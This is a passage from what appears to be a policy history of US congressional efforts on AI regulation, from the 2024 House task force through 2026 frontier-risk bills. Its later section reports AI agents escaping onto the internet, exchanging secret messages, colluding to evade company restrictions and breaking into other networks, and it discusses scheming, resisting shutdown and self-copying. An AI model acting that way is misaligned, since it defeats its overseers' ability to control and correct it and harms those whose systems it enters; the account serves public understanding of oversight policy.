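3. protect against risks and harms
4. equip the government with AI
5. keep regulation by sector
6. proceed incrementally
7. keep humans at the center of policy.

The task force's principles list innovation before protection, as House leaders did when they announced the group. The principles about whether an issue is new, regulating by sector and acting incrementally matter more than this order, because together they determine when Congress should act at all.

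### Asking whether an issue is new to AI

The task force wanted lawmakers to find out, before writing a rule, whether AI had created a new problem or changed an existing one. A lender who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer program makes the decision, so a separate AI law might only duplicate the existing one. Other problems, in the report's words, are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist".

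Obernolte thought most problems were familiar. He said AI was "already largely regulated" in the United States and that people who feared otherwise were wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, agreed and gave the example of cyber theft, which is already illegal. The group therefore saw more value in giving police and regulators what they need to enforce the law.

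This principle is useful but limited when applied to catastrophic risk. Making a biological weapon is already a federal crime, so a lawmaker could reasonably list AI-assisted attacks among the old problems. But punishing the attacker afterwards would not help the victims, and in December 2024 no federal statute required a developer to check whether its model could teach someone to make such a weapon.

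Loss of control is a much clearer case. No agency had experience with software that resists correction or copies itself to avoid being shut down, and no older law was written with such software in mind, so loss of control would be "truly new" by the task force's own definition. A lawmaker who applied the principle strictly and thought the danger was real would have to treat it as one of the strongest candidates for new legislation.

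### Regulation by sector

The task force called for "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", a phrase quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Under this approach, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles AI in medical devices and banking regulators handle AI in lending, because each agency already knows its field and has legal powers there. Congress would fill gaps in those powers and help agencies hire people who understand AI, rather than create a single AI regulator.

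This approach makes sense because an error in a film recommendation and an error in a cancer scan call for different rules, even if the same model made both. Obernolte also pointed out that focusing on harmful effects spares Congress from defining AI exactly, a problem hard enough that the task force gave it a separate appendix.

The approach also allows safety checks before release, although its critics sometimes treated it as if it didn't. For example, the FDA reviews many medical devices, including devices that use AI, before they go on sale. A developer can therefore face a strict burden of proof in one sector and almost none in another.

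Frontier models are difficult to regulate by sector because they don't belong to one. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and explain virology, and a company may release it without advertising any of these uses. The FDA could examine a diagnostic product built on the model, but it would have no obvious reason to examine whether the model could break into computer networks. The AI Safety Institute studied such capabilities but had no power over developers. Regulation by sector leaves this gap unless Congress also treats frontier development as a sector, as Bourgon's proposed licensing office would have done.

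### Taking small steps

The task force argued for incremental legislation because AI was changing quickly and Congress could not expect any single law to be final. Obernolte called it "foolish" to think that lawmakers understood AI well enough to regulate it completely with "one big bill", a remark NetChoice quoted with approval.

Small steps are attractive when lawmakers can see what a rule does and correct it. A badly designed disclosure rule, for example, costs companies some money until Congress amends it. But this approach depends on Congress returning to the subject and on nothing irreversible happening in the meantime. It was already doubtful in December 2024 that Congress would return to it, since none of the six bills cited in the Senate roadmap had become law.

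An incremental approach leaves open which step to take first. A law requiring the few frontier AI companies to test their models for biological and cyber capabilities would be a small step by most standards. It would cover far fewer businesses than a privacy law, which the task force was willing to recommend.

### Where catastrophic risk appears

None of the report's 15 chapters is about catastrophic risk. An appendix lists 15 areas for future exploration, which the task force considered important but had not had time to treat properly. Neither AGI nor loss of control is among them. Antitrust is on the list, and Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty complained that it had been put in the appendix.

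The Senate roadmap had a short risk chapter, a paragraph on AGI and a tentative preference for regulating models by capability. The House task force's report is later and much longer but contains less on these subjects, and it covers dangerous capabilities only in chapters about other topics.

The chapter on open and closed systems mainly discusses whether developers should publish a model's weights, which let anyone run and modify the model. Members credited open models with encouraging research and competition. They also recognized that criminals could misuse these models, foreign rivals could build on them, and existing harms, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, could get worse. They did not find enough evidence to restrict open models, but they did not rule out restrictions later.

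Watching for evidence of harm can improve future decisions about open models, but it does little to reverse past ones, because a company cannot take back published weights. If the government discovers a year later that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, it can discourage the next release, but copies of the old model will remain on private computers worldwide. Bengio had wanted a regulator to decide before publication for this reason.

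**National security.** Task force members recognized that AI can both protect and threaten the country. They wrote at length about China, which had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications and journal publications, and feared that the Chinese Communist Party would apply lower standards when turning AI into weapons. They also wanted American forces to be able to use AI anywhere in the world, even when an enemy is disrupting their communications.

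In this account, AI is dangerous because of who has it, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. The account leaves out the danger of a system that its own operators cannot control, which would be as much of a problem in an American data center as in a Chinese one.

The chapter on research supports better methods of evaluating AI, common technical standards and American leadership in setting them. People worried about catastrophe wanted all of these, since nobody can write a sound rule about dangerous capabilities without a reliable way to measure them. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, described the approach as "industry-led". The task force supported better tests but did not recommend that Congress require companies to run them before releasing a frontier model.

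### The case for acting on demonstrated harm

In the report's discussion of fake content, members acknowledged public alarm but advised policymakers to focus on "demonstrable" harms instead of speculative ones. They took a similar position on open models.

Focusing on demonstrable harms is a good standard for regulating speech. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to ban a false image merely because it might mislead someone, and a vague law against deceptive content could also cover satire. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the task force for being careful on this issue and for looking at "real – not speculative – harms". He also wanted the government to improve its ability to monitor AI and detect threats to privacy, elections or safety.

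Supporters then extended the argument from speech to AI in general, saying that a rule imposes burdens as soon as it takes effect, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never occur. Chilson noted that AI could reduce deadly errors in medical diagnosis, so a rule that delays a good product can also lead to deaths. Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* accused the Biden administration of trying to anticipate every possible harm and leaving developers unsure what the law required. The paper favored applying existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and safety, as the government does with other products.

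The case of GPT-2 gives this argument some support. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of this text generator, which is primitive by present standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of it. If Congress had written permanent rules based on those first fears, it would have restricted a fairly harmless program. But the delay did little harm and gave researchers time to check whether the fears were justified.

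The comparison with other products is weaker than Reason Foundation suggests. Drug and passenger aircraft manufacturers must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything. Congress imposed those duties because waiting for injuries had led to too much harm. So "like any other product" could mean a lawsuit after an accident or years of testing before a sale, depending on the product.

### Why a catastrophe is different

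Under a standard of demonstrated harm, Congress or an agency acts after some people have been injured, in order to protect everyone else. A catastrophe may leave no one else to protect. Courts cannot compensate the dead, and even if some victims survived to sue, few companies could pay for damage on that scale.

The standard also gives rare disasters too little weight. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths, but only the certain deaths would be likely to produce evidence for a hearing quickly. The disaster would most likely not happen for years, and its absence would look like proof that the fear was speculative.

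Supporters of the standard can reasonably reply that if lawmakers may regulate on the basis of a harm nobody can demonstrate, it is hard to see what would count against any rule. Ng's chain of tiny probabilities and Bengio's warnings cannot both be right, and Congress has no good way to choose between them just by listening to the two men. Requiring evidence at least protects the public from rules based on whichever prediction is most frightening.

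Much of this disagreement depends on what "demonstrable" means. If it means that harm has already happened, the standard cannot prevent a first catastrophe. But experiments can also demonstrate a danger before anyone is hurt, as when car makers crash cars with dummies inside. The RAND experiment on planning biological attacks, which Casagrande described to senators, was a test of this kind.

Under that reading, the task force's interest in evaluation could support a strong safety law. Developers would test for specified capabilities, and a bad result would provide the evidence needed to justify restrictions. But the approach lacks a requirement that developers look for that evidence. The company that builds a model usually knows the most about it and has the easiest access to it before release. If restrictions depend on evidence and the company doesn't have to run tests or share the results,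 it benefits from not finding any.

The other open question is whether a series of smaller accidents would precede a catastrophe. If it did, and Congress reacted, incremental regulation might be quick enough, and Obernolte's position would be quite reasonable. His position is much less reasonable if the first competent AI-assisted biological attack could be a large one, or if an AI system behaved well until it was able to escape control. The task force did not discuss which case was more likely.

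The House process was innovation-first in how it assigned the burden of proof. Anyone who wanted a new limit had to identify a demonstrable harm that existing law and agencies could not handle, while developers did not have to demonstrate safety.

### Praise, and two kinds of criticism

*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses in the three days after the report's publication. Supporters of light regulation were mostly delighted. Chilson liked the report's optimism and its rejection of "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios". The description is his, but other readers probably saw the report similarly, since it had no chapter on catastrophe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute praised its flexible and incremental approach. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought it showed precisely what to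 regulate and who should do it. That is a generous reading, since the report endorsed no bill.

Business groups had asked for much the same thing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the report's findings "closely align" with its own call for rules specific to each sector. Obernolte had already favored this approach, so the agreement does not show that the Chamber persuaded the task force.

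Several civil rights advocates viewed the House report more favorably than the Senate roadmap. Wiley had said the roadmap's focus on innovation overshadowed the harms. She thought the House report balanced the two, and she thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure the task force considered civil rights. Venzke, who had criticized the senators over tenant screening and surveillance, called the House report an important step because it acknowledged that facial recognition and other systems were already harming people. Both still wanted legislation, and Wiley asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI.

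Part of the reason is surely that the House gave civil rights a chapter with specific recommendations. A focus on demonstrable harm also helps people who already have evidence. An advocate can cite a wrongful arrest or a rejected mortgage application at a hearing, but Bengio could not offer comparable evidence of a future loss of control over AI.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute wrote that the task force was "gesturing towards" real harms while offering few meaningful ways to deal with them, and that the report leaned heavily toward rapid adoption even where nobody had shown much benefit. If critics must demonstrate harm before Congress restricts AI, it seems fair to ask promoters to demonstrate benefits before Congress encourages its use in defense or medicine.

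Brennan also pointed out that in the same week, both chambers had quickly passed the annual defense bill, which contained provisions to speed up the military's use of AI. Protections against AI's harms were still only the subject of a report.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, made the most direct attack on the burden of proof. She called the approach "ex-post", meaning that it deals with harm after it happens, and judged it inadequate for AI safety. She wanted companies to build in safety early in development and to meet basic transparency requirements. She cited social media, where in her view Congress had waited more than 20 years and left users unprotected. The example is useful because it involves ordinary products rather than a speculative threat such as extinction. Even with such products, waiting for proof can let a company become so large and familiar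 that rules are hard to introduce later.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic risk, gave a more mixed verdict. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the report a "landmark" and welcomed its support for more work on standards and evaluation. He highlighted the passages that most helped his cause, including the one on truly new capabilities. But earlier in 2024 his group had published a model bill that would require permits for the most advanced AI systems, and the task force recommended nothing like it. The report gave Green-Lowe some language to quote in future meetings with congressional staff, but not a proposal that a committee could mark up.

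### From a proposed study to a moratorium

The report's chapter on state law turned out to be its most consequential. It described several ways Congress could use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, for AI. Congress could write uniform national rules, set a minimum standard that states may exceed, set a maximum that they may not, or temporarily prohibit state action. Members also recognized that states can experiment and adapt rules to local needs. They recommended only that Congress commission a study of federal and state AI laws across sectors.

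That compromise satisfied few of the people who cared most about the subject. Thierer wrote that the task force "completely punts" on preemption, and warned that strict state laws could make its other recommendations irrelevant. Chilson complained of a "growing thicket of state laws". Venzke took the opposite view, arguing that federal law should set minimum standards that states could add to. Castro found support for a unified national framework in the chapter, which suggests that most readers could find support for their own views in it.

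In May 2025, House Republicans took up one of the options on the list by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to their main budget bill. Obernolte defended the moratorium in committee, pointing to the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would suspend. It departed sharply from the task force's advice that Congress move incrementally and gather evidence. A ten-year ban covering nearly every subject in AI was neither incremental nor based on the study the task force had recommended. A supporter could still argue that it only preserved the status quo while Congress worked on something better.

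In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made accepting the moratorium a condition for states to receive certain federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about the moratorium's effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

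The vote mattered for more than music because states were then the most likely source of binding rules on catastrophic risk. In September, California enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed with a frontier safety law in December. If the moratorium had passed, the two states probably could not have enforced these laws.

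Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to prepare a proposal for Congress. Two days earlier Jeffries had announced an AI commission made up only of Democrats, with Lieu among its leaders, whereas the House task force of 2024 had been bipartisan.

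Obernolte and Lieu kept working together on narrower bills. In May 2025 they introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored in the Senate. The bill would protect employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report lawbreaking or a serious danger to public safety. It would not require companies to test their models, but it addresses one weakness of the demonstrable-harm standard, because an employee may have seen evidence that the company has no duty to publish.

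Their other bills also follow the task force's principles fairly closely. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the task force, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to give researchers more computing power. In November Lieu and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and another former member, proposed higher penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. Fraud was already a crime, so the bill only needed to adjust existing law.

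In March 2026 the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump had ordered. The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own sectors, with help from industry-led standards. The administration had adopted the task force's preference for sectoral regulation, but it also sought broad preemption, which the task force had declined to recommend.

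## The legislators who sought binding rules on extreme risks

Few members of Congress proposed binding federal rules on catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted licenses for powerful models. Mitt Romney wanted safeguards against AI-assisted weapons and worked with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had the narrower aim of keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons. No committee reported any of their proposals.

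| Proposal | Place in the leaders' processes | Committee route | Furthest point reached | Trace in the roadmap or House report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch bill (Markey, Lieu), April 2023 | Lieu co-chaired the task force; Markey had no post | Armed Services in both chambers | Introduced; no floor vote | Indirect: both discuss oversight of autonomous weapons |
| Licensing framework (Blumenthal, Hawley), September 2023 | Schumer asked both for help; neither was a host | Hearing in their own Judiciary subcommittee; no bill to mark up | Published outline | Neither document recommends licenses |
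| Extreme-risk framework (Romney, Reed, Moran, King), April 2024 | None; they addressed it to the four hosts | None, since it was not a bill | Published outline | The roadmap does not mention it |
| Extreme-risk bill (the same four and Maggie Hassan), December 2024 | None | Senate Commerce; no hearing or markup | Introduced weeks before that Congress ended | Too late for either |

The table leaves out Graham and Warren's bill, which Communications Daily described as the first to envision an AI licensing regime. The bill mainly addressed the power of large technology platforms rather than catastrophic risks.

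### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They released their framework on 8 September 2023, five days before the first Insight Forum.

Its main proposal was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

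The license was closer to approval of a company's procedures than of a particular model. The framework required a testing program but did not specify which results would stop a release. Depending on how strict the regulator was, it could have demanded the kind of proof Bengio and Russell wanted or accepted paperwork alone.

The text also doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. Blumenthal and Hawley still belong among the legislators who sought binding rules on extreme risks, because their proposed licensing requirement would have covered every frontier model and they aired those dangers at a public hearing.

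Besides licensing, the framework would let people sue AI companies for violating their privacy or civil rights or causing other harm that courts recognize, and Section 230 would not protect the companies. Developers would have to disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and let independent researchers examine how well the models work. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them a human review. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI for children.

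A public database of serious incidents may have been the most useful of these for catastrophic risk. If small accidents come before a large one, it could give Congress some warning.

The framework would restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The law firm Mintz's newsletter *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) quotes Blumenthal comparing this to nuclear proliferation, where the United States cooperates with some adversaries on safety but keeps its companies from helping their weapons programs. In June, he and Hawley had sent Meta a letter criticizing its release of LLaMA, an open model, to selected researchers.

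Some people who accepted that AI needed rules opposed licensing. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing agencies were able to regulate AI. Rubio objected that an American license would give the government no control over products that companies use in China or India. He was right, but in 2023 the leading frontier developers were American or did much of their business in the United States, so a license could still have covered most of the models that worried Bengio.

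Even Hawley sounded lukewarm at times. A week after releasing the framework, he told Communications Daily that a licensing regime could be "sensible" if it made a company's operations more transparent.

### The hearings that ran alongside the forums

The subcommittee held three hearings on AI rules in 2023, and together they covered much of the same ground as the forums.

Altman testified at the first hearing, on 16 May. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licenses, according to the Press Herald. The best-known AI company therefore supported the framework's central idea before the senators wrote it down.

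At the second hearing, on 25 July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified with Bengio and Russell. He warned that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large biological attacks. The framework Blumenthal and Hawley released six weeks later did not name this risk.

The third hearing took place on 12 September, the day before Schumer's first forum, and was mainly about the framework. Brad Smith of Microsoft called the framework a positive step. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that transparency and ethical principles would be half-measures without firmer limits. Smith attended the closed forum the next day, as did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the public could compare at least some of what the two companies wanted with what they told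 reporters outside the forum.

Blumenthal said at the hearing that he and Hawley hoped to turn the framework into legislation "at least by the end of this year", Mintz reported. They never introduced the full framework as a bill. The only part to reach the Senate floor was the removal of Section 230 protection from generative AI, which the two had proposed in a separate bill in June. Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent in December, but Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

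A subcommittee of the Commerce Committee also held an AI hearing on the same day in September, covering labels, privacy and jobs. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn was the senior Republican. Jerry Moran complained that it was "annoying" for Congress to take up AI after failing to agree on privacy. All three later supported some measure on frontier risk, although there was little sign of that at the hearing.

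### The Romney framework and the bill that followed

In a letter to the four forum hosts on 16 April 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework that covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that were general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. Developers would notify a federal overseer before training and need a license before release. The license could allow open publication of a low-risk model and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the plan but asked the senators to cover loss of control as well, since a system might cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

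The bill that followed in December, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, was softer. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a new office in the Department of Commerce that would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval". This review replaced the license, and a developer would pass it unless the government found a reason to refuse. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Romney also left the Senate.

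### Ted Lieu's record

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Lieu published an essay in the New York Times titled "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." ChatGPT had written the first paragraph. Lieu worried about self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and biased facial recognition, and he wanted a dedicated agency to regulate AI. He thought Congress knew too little to design one, so he proposed that a commission advise lawmakers first.

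Lieu signed the extinction statement that May, but the one-sentence statement didn't commit him to any particular law. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) went further, calling for international agreements modeled on the treaties that restrict nuclear and biological weapons. Lieu's next major proposal was the commission, which he put forward in a June 2023 bill with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Each party would have chosen half of the commission's 20 members. Congress didn't create it, but the House task force Lieu later co-chaired had a similar balance between the parties.

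His binding proposal was about nuclear weapons. In April 2023 he and Markey introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, with Buck and Don Beyer among the House sponsors. The bill would have barred the government from spending money on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its target, without meaningful human control. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a person involved in such decisions, so the bill would have required little change, but it would have prevented a later administration from dropping the policy without going back to Congress.

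The bill restricts the military, not AI developers, and it would apply to crude programs as well as frontier models. Lieu was therefore only a borderline risk champion at this stage, as was Markey. In July 2023, Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also proposed that health officials assess whether AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but that bill put no limits on developers.

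The roadmap asked committees to consider whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons into law, and the House report recommended continued oversight of such policies. Of the three main ideas in the table, Lieu and Markey's nuclear launch bill may have had the most later success, as it is the only one with a recognizable counterpart in federal law. In December 2024 the annual defense law stated that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This statement of policy is much weaker than a ban on spending, and Congress might have adopted it without Lieu and Markey.

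### What they said about the leaders' processes

Hawley was the only one of these legislators who openly attacked the forums. He skipped the first one and told Communications Daily that week that the key was to write legislation not "dictated by tech moguls". He objected to who had the senators' attention. At the time, he was sponsoring a bipartisan bill on deceptive election ads with Klobuchar, one of the chairs Schumer had asked to find agreement.

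Romney's group was much friendlier. Their letter thanked the four hosts for educating senators and staff, then asked them to include catastrophic risks in any comprehensive framework, in addition to work on fraud, bias and jobs. The group wanted comments rather than a vote. In a release from Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney called the proposal a "starting point for discussion", although Reed said, "We can't wait to act."

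A footnote in the group's letter cites Rocco Casagrande's statement on AI and biological attacks, submitted to the eighth forum, which covered doomsday scenarios. That forum therefore informed at least one proposal for binding rules, though the proposal did not come from the forum's hosts.

But the letter relies more on ordinary committee work. It cites September 2023 testimony to a Homeland Security subcommittee that Hassan chaired, with Romney as its senior Republican. Witnesses warned that the government might lack the authority to respond to risks from frontier models. The letter also quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who told the Energy Committee that a small group with powerful AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.

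Lieu helped run the task force and signed its report, so he had little reason to attack it. In September 2026, he privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Unlike the task force, such a committee could have the power to consider bills.

### The risk evaluation bill of 2025

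Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with a bill narrower than their framework, but which addressed catastrophic risk far more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

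The program would look for "loss-of-control" scenarios and for "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It would test how easily people could trick a model into misbehaving and develop plans for containing dangerous systems. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licenses. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, and the bill lists nationalization as one option.

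The senators had therefore postponed the license they had wanted in 2023 until the government had evidence. The stated purpose of their bill is to base regulation on "empirical testing", which fits the House task force's views quite well. But the bill would make companies help produce the evidence, which the task force had not recommended.

The bill has some weaknesses. A developer that takes part could release its model even if the results were alarming, because the ban applies only to companies that don't cooperate. The definition of loss of control also includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so an ordinary software bug could qualify. And more efficient training might let dangerous models fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which the secretary could not lower unless Congress passed a resolution approving the change.

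The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, rather than to Judiciary, where its sponsors had held their hearings. Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as chair of a Commerce subcommittee, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry might stop it. In June, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed no action after the referral.

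### New bills after the accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies acknowledged that they had lost control of their systems. This was the kind of demonstrated danger that the House task force had wanted to see before acting. In July the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders' office. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' networks. In early September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned of existential risks.

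Hawley and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill. In a letter that Solender obtained, they argued that the recent attacks had removed any doubt about the harm AI agents could do, and that industry-led testing was not enough.

They now had plenty of company. None of the measures below had become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Main sponsors or negotiators | What it would do | Stage reached |
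|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Require developers to take part in federal testing | Referred to Senate Commerce; sponsors asked for a vote |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards | Announced in March 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Require a shutdown switch that a person can operate | House bill |
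| Frontier Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Set comprehensive federal rules | Draft in June 2026; sponsors promoting a bill in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Announced in September 2026 |
| Commerce Committee draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Create a duty to prevent catastrophe; let the government block models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
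| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced in September 2026 |

By then, politicians were using the language of danger loosely, and the last House bill is an example. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, gave it an alarming name, but Common Dreams reported that its guidelines for organizations using AI agents would be voluntary. This bill alone therefore doesn't place them among the legislators who sought binding rules on extreme risks.

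Lieu's bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (not the Kansas senator behind the framework), would require AI companies to build a human-activated off switch into their systems. "Kill switch" can also mean a stronger power. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. A company's own switch helps when a system disobeys its operators, and the government's power would also help when the operators don't want to stop. Neither would be much use against a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

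Jay Obernolte's position had changed more than Lieu's. In 2024 he called it foolish to think Congress knew enough to regulate AI completely with one big bill. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September Obernolte and Trahan were promoting the Frontier Act, which Solender described as a comprehensive regulation bill.

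### Sanders and the case for a ban

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, took the most restrictive approach, starting with data centers. His March 2026 bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026) opens its findings with experts' warnings of catastrophe. The sponsors also wanted to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026).

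Under existing law, developers can keep building while Congress is deadlocked over safety rules. The moratorium would make them wait, so the industry would start to want Congress to pass those rules.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

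The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and make companies remove dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

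*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Part of the Sanders definition closely resembles the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, but theirs is much harder to meet. It requires a system to match people in most domains, to work on its own for long periods, and to be potentially able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The Sanders definition requires only broad human-level ability. Frontier models in late 2026 arguably already have that, so a court could read the ban as covering products that people use every day. That would go well beyond the sponsors' stated target of AI too powerful to control.

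The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. It is hard to see how officials could destroy a system capable of overthrowing a government, so the bill would depend mostly on the pause and on monitoring models early.

### The Senate leaders take up catastrophic risk

By September 2026, senators including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating over rules similar to those Blumenthal and Hawley had sought. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court.

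The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats. He canceled a markup scheduled before the August recess but said in September that the committee might hold one.

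The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Speaker Johnson had already indicated that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. He warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

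Cantwell, by then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own plan in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. It is an outline for later legislation, like the one Blumenthal and Hawley published three years earlier.

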